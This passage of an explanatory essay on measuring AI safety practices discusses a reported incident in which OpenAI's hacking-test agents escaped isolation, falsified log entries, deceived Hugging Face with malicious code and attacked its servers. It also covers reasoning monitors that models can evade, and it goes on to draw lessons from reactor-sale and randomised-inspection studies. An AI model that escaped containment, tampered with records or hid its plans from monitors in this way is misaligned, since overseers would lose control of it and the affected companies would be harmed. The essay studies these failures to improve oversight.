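| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Passing a hoop test raises the odds about as little as a straw in the wind does, but failing one divides them by 20.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher starts with even odds between the scoring explanation and the answer-key explanation. One piece of evidence is four times as likely under the scoring explanation as under the answer-key explanation, and another is twice as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 2, or 8 to 1 in favour of the scoring explanation. That is a probability of 89 percent, assuming one of the two explanations is correct.

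The independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose the first piece of evidence is an agent's reasoning about the scorer, and the second is the message it posts a moment later asking others for the scorer's code. The message mostly repeats the reasoning. If an agent that reasons this way would always post such a message, whatever its real motive, the message provides no further evidence about that motive and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

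With hundreds of agents, this mistake can produce far too much confidence. If each agent that mentioned the scorer doubled the odds, ten of them would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. But nearly all of the agents were copies of one model and had been reading the same message board, so their mentions aren't independent evidence. If that model tends to write about scorers whatever it is doing, perhaps because so much of its training involved them, then every copy will do so, and their agreement may reflect only that tendency. By the same formula used for models from the same company, with a correlation of 0.5 between copies (also an invented figure), 100 agents count as about two independent ones.

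A researcher learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as what the agents did when they had nothing to gain by talking about the scorer. The risky experiments on the scorer are therefore stronger evidence than another fifty statements of interest in it.

### Can anyone trust the records?

Agents found a way to falsify the commands and results recorded in the log, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain examples. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case that the investigators already knew of. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious trials. The investigators concede that a very skilful forgery might leave no trace, but argue that they would then expect to see some moderately skilful attempts as well, and they saw none.

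The falsified log entries only slightly weaken the evidence on motive. They concern commands and their results, whereas that evidence comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning. Agents that explained why they wanted to tamper with the logs meant to fool the scorer, not a human investigator. The falsified entries are a bigger problem for establishing who did what and when. Hugging Face provides an outside check on this, because during its own investigation it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

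Using an AI model to read the transcripts is more worrying. Many of them run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check. They found that it had left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

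Their defence is that nobody could have read so much in six days without AI, which is true. But they could have tested the finding on motive with fairly little work. If people had labelled a random 20 of the 100 agents without seeing the model's labels, and mostly agreed with them, the 60–30 split would deserve much more trust. A model from another company could also have repeated the whole analysis, although it might have made some of the same mistakes.

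OpenAI's control over the investigation has drawn the sharpest criticism. The company set the dates, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. Critics said that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that an investigation isn't independent if its subject can edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some critics want outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as official air accident investigators.

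Wijk and colleagues answered part of this in advance. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what their report notes. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they described gaps. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from calling in outsiders affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

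The critics' case is fairly weak on motive. The published finding differs from OpenAI's own account, so the company evidently didn't use its powers to make the two agree. The criticism is much stronger on the questions that the agreement excluded, especially why staff let the test continue on June 27. OpenAI's technical report doesn't fill that gap. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. For process tracing, what those employees knew and thought that day would be some of the most valuable evidence.

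### Which practice would have prevented the attack?

To find out which safety practice would have helped, a researcher can ask at each step of the incident what would have happened if OpenAI had done one thing differently. Nearly all the evidence for answering this question comes from OpenAI.

The incident tested one practice, repairing known flaws, and showed that it was not enough to contain the agents. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the route that agents had used to take control of the shared service, withdrew the credentials they had relied on and rebuilt the service. Agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming.

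Acting on the warnings would probably have prevented the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The team that had seen the messages in late May never conveyed their significance to the people who handled the outage in July. If OpenAI had halted its hacking tests on June 27 until it understood the message board, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running on July 11. The same attack might still have happened in August if the tests had resumed under the same conditions.

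OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not used on these tests at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI has since made its monitors better at spotting exactly this kind of behaviour, so the current system has an advantage that no monitor would have had in July. An alert also might not have led anyone to stop the test. On June 27, people investigated an alert and let the test continue.

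The instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products might also have helped. In later experiments, they made models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, a 100-fold reduction would leave seven. Seven could have been enough for the attack, since a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read files on its servers. But with so few agents to start it, the attack might never have spread. In the actual incident, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack began to spread joined it quickly.

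Impossible exercises clearly contributed to the attack. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is better evidence than most comparisons between companies, because the agents didn't choose their exercises and nearly all the agents ran on the same model. It is hard to think of a difference between the agents that would explain so large a gap. Removing the unsolved exercises might not have prevented the attack, because agents with other exercises also used the board. It would also have made the test less useful for measuring the strongest models.

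The agents couldn't have attacked Hugging Face without reaching the internet, so an environment with no route to it would have prevented the attack. This is the most secure conclusion, about as certain as the claim that a longer runway would have saved the Boeing 737. But having no route to the internet is a result rather than a practice, and OpenAI had tested its isolation and thought it worked.

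### Why a failed barrier may still be a good one

Tracing one incident can identify a barrier that failed, but it can't show how well that barrier works on average, partly because investigators study incidents, which are by definition cases where the barriers failed.

Suppose a monitor stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts. After 100 attempts there has been one incident, and its investigators correctly report that the monitor failed. If a second company has a monitor that stops nothing and faces a single escape attempt, its investigators will report the same thing. To tell the two monitors apart, someone has to count the attempts each one stopped.

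The average effect also depends on conditions that vary between companies. Removing impossible exercises may have a large effect at a developer that runs thousands of persistent agents for days, and none at one that stops every agent after an hour. Monitoring an agent's reasoning helps less if the model has learned to leave its plans out of that reasoning, as Google's did. The July attack is one case at one company, with a research model that nobody else has. Other developers can use it to decide what to check in their own systems, but not to estimate how much safer each measure would make them.

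### Many changes at once

By late August, OpenAI had responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also restricted internet access and begun monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

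These are sensible reactions to a serious incident, and no responsible company would spread them over several years to help researchers. But introducing them at about the same time makes their separate effects very hard to measure. Pausing training, removing internet access and halting jobs faster can combine in eight ways, and OpenAI has experience of roughly two: none of the three, and all of them together. If a long period without incidents follows, researchers could attribute it only to the whole package. A pause also reduces the number of agents at work, so there would be fewer incidents during it even if every other change were useless.

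A short period without another attack wouldn't even show that the package works. If such attacks would otherwise happen once a year on average, the chance of six months without one would be about 61 percent with no improvement. There has also been a further incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI paused training again from September 20 to October 1.

OpenAI could learn more by studying its own systems than by waiting. In August, some research work was resuming under the new controls while other work waited for upgrades. If OpenAI chose the order at random, it could compare how often agents in each group tried to get out. It will more likely restart the safest work first, which would make the controls look better than they are. Simulated attacks avoid this problem. OpenAI is already building automated tests of its isolation, and it could switch off one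 barrier at a time in a sealed copy of its systems and count how many attacks get past the rest.

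## Nuclear plant sales and randomised inspections: designs from other industries

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened many controls at about the same time, so it is very hard to learn which of them help. Researchers who study older industries have sometimes had better evidence. When American states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors and kept the rest, and the operators of all the reactors kept reporting the same kinds of minor mishaps to the government. In California, the state's workplace safety agency randomly selected some of the businesses it inspected. AI developers and regulators could copy parts of both arrangements.

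### The sale of 48 reactors

Until the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. Regulators set the utilities' prices to cover costs plus a return on investment, so a utility earned much the same whether its reactor ran well or badly. The independent companies that began buying reactors in 1999 had to sell their power at market prices. Each extra hour of operation at a typical plant earned them about $120,000 in profit, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*.

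These companies bought 48 of the 103 reactors covered in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011), an early draft of a paper on the sales. They bought 36 between 1999 and 2002 and the other 12 between 2004 and 2007. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Others expected better management to make the plants safer.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. In a shorter account for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) describes four measures: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman calls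 the estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but the results held up under several versions of the analysis.

The comparison is more trustworthy than one between AI companies with and without safety frameworks, because state policy on electricity markets largely decided which reactors were sold, and states set that policy to make electricity cheaper, not in response to reactors' safety records. In every state where regulators pushed utilities to sell their power stations, except California, utilities sold their nuclear plants too.

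The reactors were still not chosen for sale at random. Most of the sold reactors are in the Northeast and Midwest, while two-thirds of the others are in the South, so anything that affected only one region after 1999 could look like an effect of the sales. Utilities also sold seven of the ten reactors that had shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and a reactor that has just come out of long repairs may run more safely whoever owns it. Davis and Wolfram found similar gains in electricity output when they left those reactors out, which suggests the shutdowns don't explain the gains in output, but they could still explain any improvement in safety.

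### Why the reports were so useful

The operator of every American reactor must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, each day what percentage of the reactor's capacity is in use, and explain any figure below 100 percent. If the reactor has shut down completely, the operator must report whether staff shut it down or a safety system did so automatically. Davis and Wolfram had every report for the 4,017 days from 1999 to 2009.

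In those 11 years the reactors had 831 automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, or 0.73 per reactor per year. A researcher can therefore study safety without waiting for a meltdown. But Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study has to assume that plants with fewer minor events also have a lower risk of disaster.

A plant's duty to report was the same before and after a sale. Two earlier studies of deregulation relied on a financial form that utilities complete but independent producers don't, so the studies could cover only the years before the sales. SB 53's incident reports have the same gap, because developers outside the law don't have to file them.

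A rough calculation shows how much the scram reports can detect. Suppose the 48 sold reactors and the 55 others each run for ten years at the average rate. The two groups would have about 350 and 401 scrams, and the uncertainty in the ratio between them depends on those counts:

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/350 + 1/401) ≈ 0.073

A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is a fall of just under 20 percent. Difference-in-differences also needs data from before the sales. If that earlier period is equally long and equally uncertain, the smallest fall the study is likely to detect rises to about 25 percent. Even with ten years of compulsory reports from an entire industry, a study would probably miss a 10 percent improvement.

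### Did the sales make reactors safer?

Davis and Wolfram estimated that scrams fell after a sale, with a p-value of 0.09, so they couldn't rule out chance by the usual standard. They could rule out an increase of more than 5 percent. (Hausman worked on that study as a research assistant, so the two findings are not fully independent.)

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. This could be because new owners needed years to improve their plants, or because the sold plants had fewer shutdowns by chance in those two years. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*,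 published in the same volume of the journal.

There is fairly good evidence that the sales did no great harm to routine safety, but only weak evidence that they improved it. This does not show that market competition will make AI companies careful. Hausman attributes the owners' avoidance of mishaps to the high cost of a long shutdown, an incentive that depends on a strict regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that the owners' incentives are not enough, since the law limits what they would have to pay after a catastrophe.

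The small number of owners is another reason for caution. Davis and Wolfram counted how many other reactors each reactor's operator ran. The average was below three before the sales and above six by 2009, when three companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. With six others, a reactor belongs to a group of seven, so the industry was about as concentrated as if roughly 15 companies of equal size ran the 103 reactors (103 / 7). Before the sales, the equivalent figure was more than 25 companies.

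Reactors with the same operator share managers and procedures, just as models from one AI company share staff and training methods. If the correlation between two such reactors were 0.3 (an invented figure), the formula for effective sample size would give 103 / (1 + 6 × 0.3), or about 37 independent reactors. Davis and Wolfram accounted for similarities between reactors at the same plant but not between plants with the same owner, so their p-value of 0.09 may be too low. Davis and Wolfram point out that the comparison would understate the effect of the sales if utilities copied the new owners' methods, although the flat output of unsold reactors during the 2000s suggests that utilities copied little.

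### Random inspections in California

Safety agencies usually inspect the workplaces they are most concerned about. One programme of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, targets businesses with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Comparing those businesses with the rest would therefore make inspections look harmful. Comparing each business with its own past would make them look more effective than they are, because a workplace inspected after a terrible year will probably have a better one next year even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even statistical matching can give highly inaccurate results.

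California's agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which avoids both errors. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Matching each inspected workplace with a similar uninspected one reduces the differences that remain after random selection. The study compared changes over time in the two groups, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review.

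Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. If both figures are right, the average cost of an injury was about 19 percent lower (0.74 / 0.91 ≈ 0.81), so inspections may have prevented severe injuries in particular. But a few very expensive claims can make up much of the total, so the cost figure is probably less certain than the injury figure.

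An effect as small as 9 percent can be detected only if the outcome is common. By the same calculation as for the reactors, an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 1,800 injuries in each group, or between four and five per workplace. If the researchers had counted only deaths, 409 workplaces would have been far too few.

Levine and colleagues also compared the two groups to test critics' claim that regulation makes companies less competitive and destroys jobs. They detected no effect on employment or wages, and no fall in sales, credit ratings or business survival. A study of this size could miss a small effect, though, and an average can hide gains at some businesses and losses at others. Watson studied manufacturing plants after surprise OSHA inspections and found that employment rose about 5 percent at lightly fined plants, compared with plants that weren't fined, and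 fell about 1 percent at heavily fined ones. The fines weren't assigned at random, so the fined plants may have differed in other ways.

The Californian study also doesn't measure any benefit from the threat of inspection. Every eligible workplace knew that an inspector might come, and some probably fixed hazards for that reason. Because the threat applied to both groups, the comparison measures only what an actual visit adds.

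### Nine AI companies in random order

A regulator or an insurer could use a similar lottery to decide when each frontier developer gets a new kind of audit. Suppose nine companies take part and there are enough auditors for three companies a year. A random draw assigns three companies to be audited at the start of each year. In the first year, researchers compare the three audited companies with the six still waiting. In the second year, they compare six audited companies with three still waiting. By the third year, every company has been audited, so there is no comparison group.

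The number of possible schedules is:

9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680

There are 1,680 possible audit schedules, whereas a single split of nine companies into four and five allows only 126 assignments. If the real schedule fits the safety data better than every alternative, a permutation test gives a p-value of one in 1,680, or 0.0006. That is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00135 for the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, which no single split of nine companies can reach. The p-value would also be valid, because a lottery would have assigned the audits.

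However, having more schedules doesn't give researchers much more information about the effect. Suppose each company's result varies by chance from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and researchers average the comparisons from the first two years. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.50σ with three waves. If four companies had the audit at once and five waited for both years, the standard error would be about 0.47σ. Under either plan, the effect would have to be roughly 1.5σ for the study to be likely to detect it, which is about a grade and a half on the index's scale for current harms. The main advantage of waves over a single split is that every company gets the audit within three years.

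A study could easily miss much of an audit programme's effect, even if the programme made every company much safer, because companies still awaiting their audits may improve too. Suppose the audit prevents 12 incidents a year at a typical company. Companies in the later waves prepare for their audits, which prevents four of those incidents before any auditor arrives. They also hire people from audited rivals or read their published reports, which prevents another two. Researchers would then observe a gap of six incidents between audited and unaudited companies instead of 12. Halving the gap quadruples the number of companies needed, so a study that would have needed nine companies would now need 36.

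Audits will probably also help some companies much more than others. If only three of the nine have serious problems for auditors to find, there is a 24 percent chance that the draw puts none of those three in the first wave, in which case the first year's comparison would show no benefit from the audits.

Researchers could reduce that risk by sorting similar companies into three groups before the draw, much as Levine and colleagues matched similar workplaces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could form one group, and each wave would take one company from every group. This leaves (3!)³, or 216, possible schedules, so the smallest possible p-value rises to one in 216. That increase is a small loss if the grouping prevents all the careful companies from ending up in the same wave.

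Some companies will try to switch waves. A developer with a major release coming might ask to move from the first wave to the third. If researchers then counted it in the third, companies would again be choosing their own treatment. Researchers would have to analyse each company in the wave it drew, even if its audit came late or never happened. This makes the estimated effect smaller but keeps the comparison fair.

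### Trials inside one company

A safety trial within a single company can include millions of users. A developer with a new fraud filter could switch it on for a random half of its accounts and compare the two halves a month later, instead of waiting for an accident like Google's to provide a comparison. Suppose one account in 10,000 is used for fraud in a month and the filter prevents a fifth of these cases. To have a good chance of detecting this, a study would need about 350 frauds in the unfiltered half, and therefore about 3.5 million accounts in each half. Detecting a 9 percent fall, like the one in Californian injuries, would take more than 18 million accounts in each half.

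Randomising accounts is better than randomising conversations. If the filter covers a random half of conversations, a fraudster can keep opening new ones until one is unfiltered, which takes two attempts on average. Nearly all the fraud would then come from unfiltered conversations, and the filter would look almost perfect even though total fraud had hardly changed. Organised criminals also open many accounts, so a careful study would randomise accounts that share a payment card or device as a group.

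AI agents can interfere with each other in the same way. A developer might test a monitor by applying it to a random half of its agents' tasks. In the July attack, though, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared one message board, so a monitored agent could have passed its plans to an unmonitored one. To prevent this, the developer would have to randomise whole environments with no contact between them, and 1,200 agents in one environment would count as a single unit.

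The company also has to measure harm the same way in both halves. If it counts fraud using the filter's reports, the filtered half will seem to have more of it. Complaints from victims or banks would be a fairer measure, because they don't depend on the filter.

A trial like this leaves half of the accounts without a protection that the company believes works. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, but most of the people at risk here would be fraud victims who may never have used the model. This objection is weaker when the company can't protect everyone at once. California's inspectors could not visit every workplace, so choosing some at random didn't reduce the number of inspections. If a company's reviewers can check only a tenth of suspicious accounts, they could always check the most alarming ones and choose the rest at random from the borderline cases. A company can also compare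 a new filter with the old one, so that every user has some protection, and end the trial early if one group does clearly worse.

Switching off a safeguard against biological weapons for half of a company's real users would be indefensible, and it would teach the company almost nothing, because attacks are so rare that the trial would very probably end with none in either half. The company can learn more by having testers try to extract dangerous instructions from a sealed copy of the model, with the safeguard randomly on or off.

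### What auditors could count

Comparing companies requires outcomes that all of them record in the same way. A January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deep access to confidential information, including how a company trains its models, how it divides its computing power, and its governance records, and would let them interview staff. Auditors would look for misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

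The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies. It has auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

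Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and change the scope when something unexpected turns up. That freedom will help auditors find problems at a given company, but it makes it harder to compare results across nine companies. For that comparison, researchers would need a short list of counts that every auditor collects in the same way. Some of these could be modelled on the nuclear industry's records.

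| Reactor record | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | Times a monitor stopped a training run, a test or an agent |
| Fires | Times an agent left its test environment, even if it did no harm |
| Serious enforcement actions | Confirmed breaches of the company's own safety framework |
| Workers' radiation exposure | Share of randomly sampled conversations with a dangerous answer |
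| Time in operation | Hours that agents ran, and number of conversations |

The last row measures exposure, which researchers need to interpret the other counts. Reactors produced much more electricity after a sale and so had more opportunity for mishaps, which means that unsafe events fell more relative to exposure than they did in total.

The first row is less reliable for AI than for reactors, because a company with a poor monitor will record few stops. Auditors could correct for this by planting the same simulated violations at every company. Suppose one company's monitor catches 80 percent of the planted violations and stops 40 real ones, while another's catches 10 percent and stops 10. The first company probably had about 50 real violations and the second about 100.

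All nine companies would have to start keeping these records before the first wave of audits. If counting began only when the auditors arrived, researchers would have no data from the companies still waiting, the same gap that the utilities' financial form left in studies of reactor sales. One solution is to give every company a Level 1 audit immediately, including the common counts, and use the lottery only to decide when each moves up to Level 2. No company would then go without an audit for the sake of the research.

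Brundage and colleagues also recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. These reviews are sensible, but their timing isn't random, since a company in trouble would get more of them. Researchers would have to record them separately from the audits assigned by lottery.

An independent body has to define the counts and make the draw. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with government approval of its standards. Such a body could do both jobs, but it would also have to decide what the public sees, because the proposal allows companies to publish redacted summaries while their boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full reports. Some redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets and security. But if a company could redact its count of escapes after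 a bad year, the published figures would be incomplete in the years that matter most.
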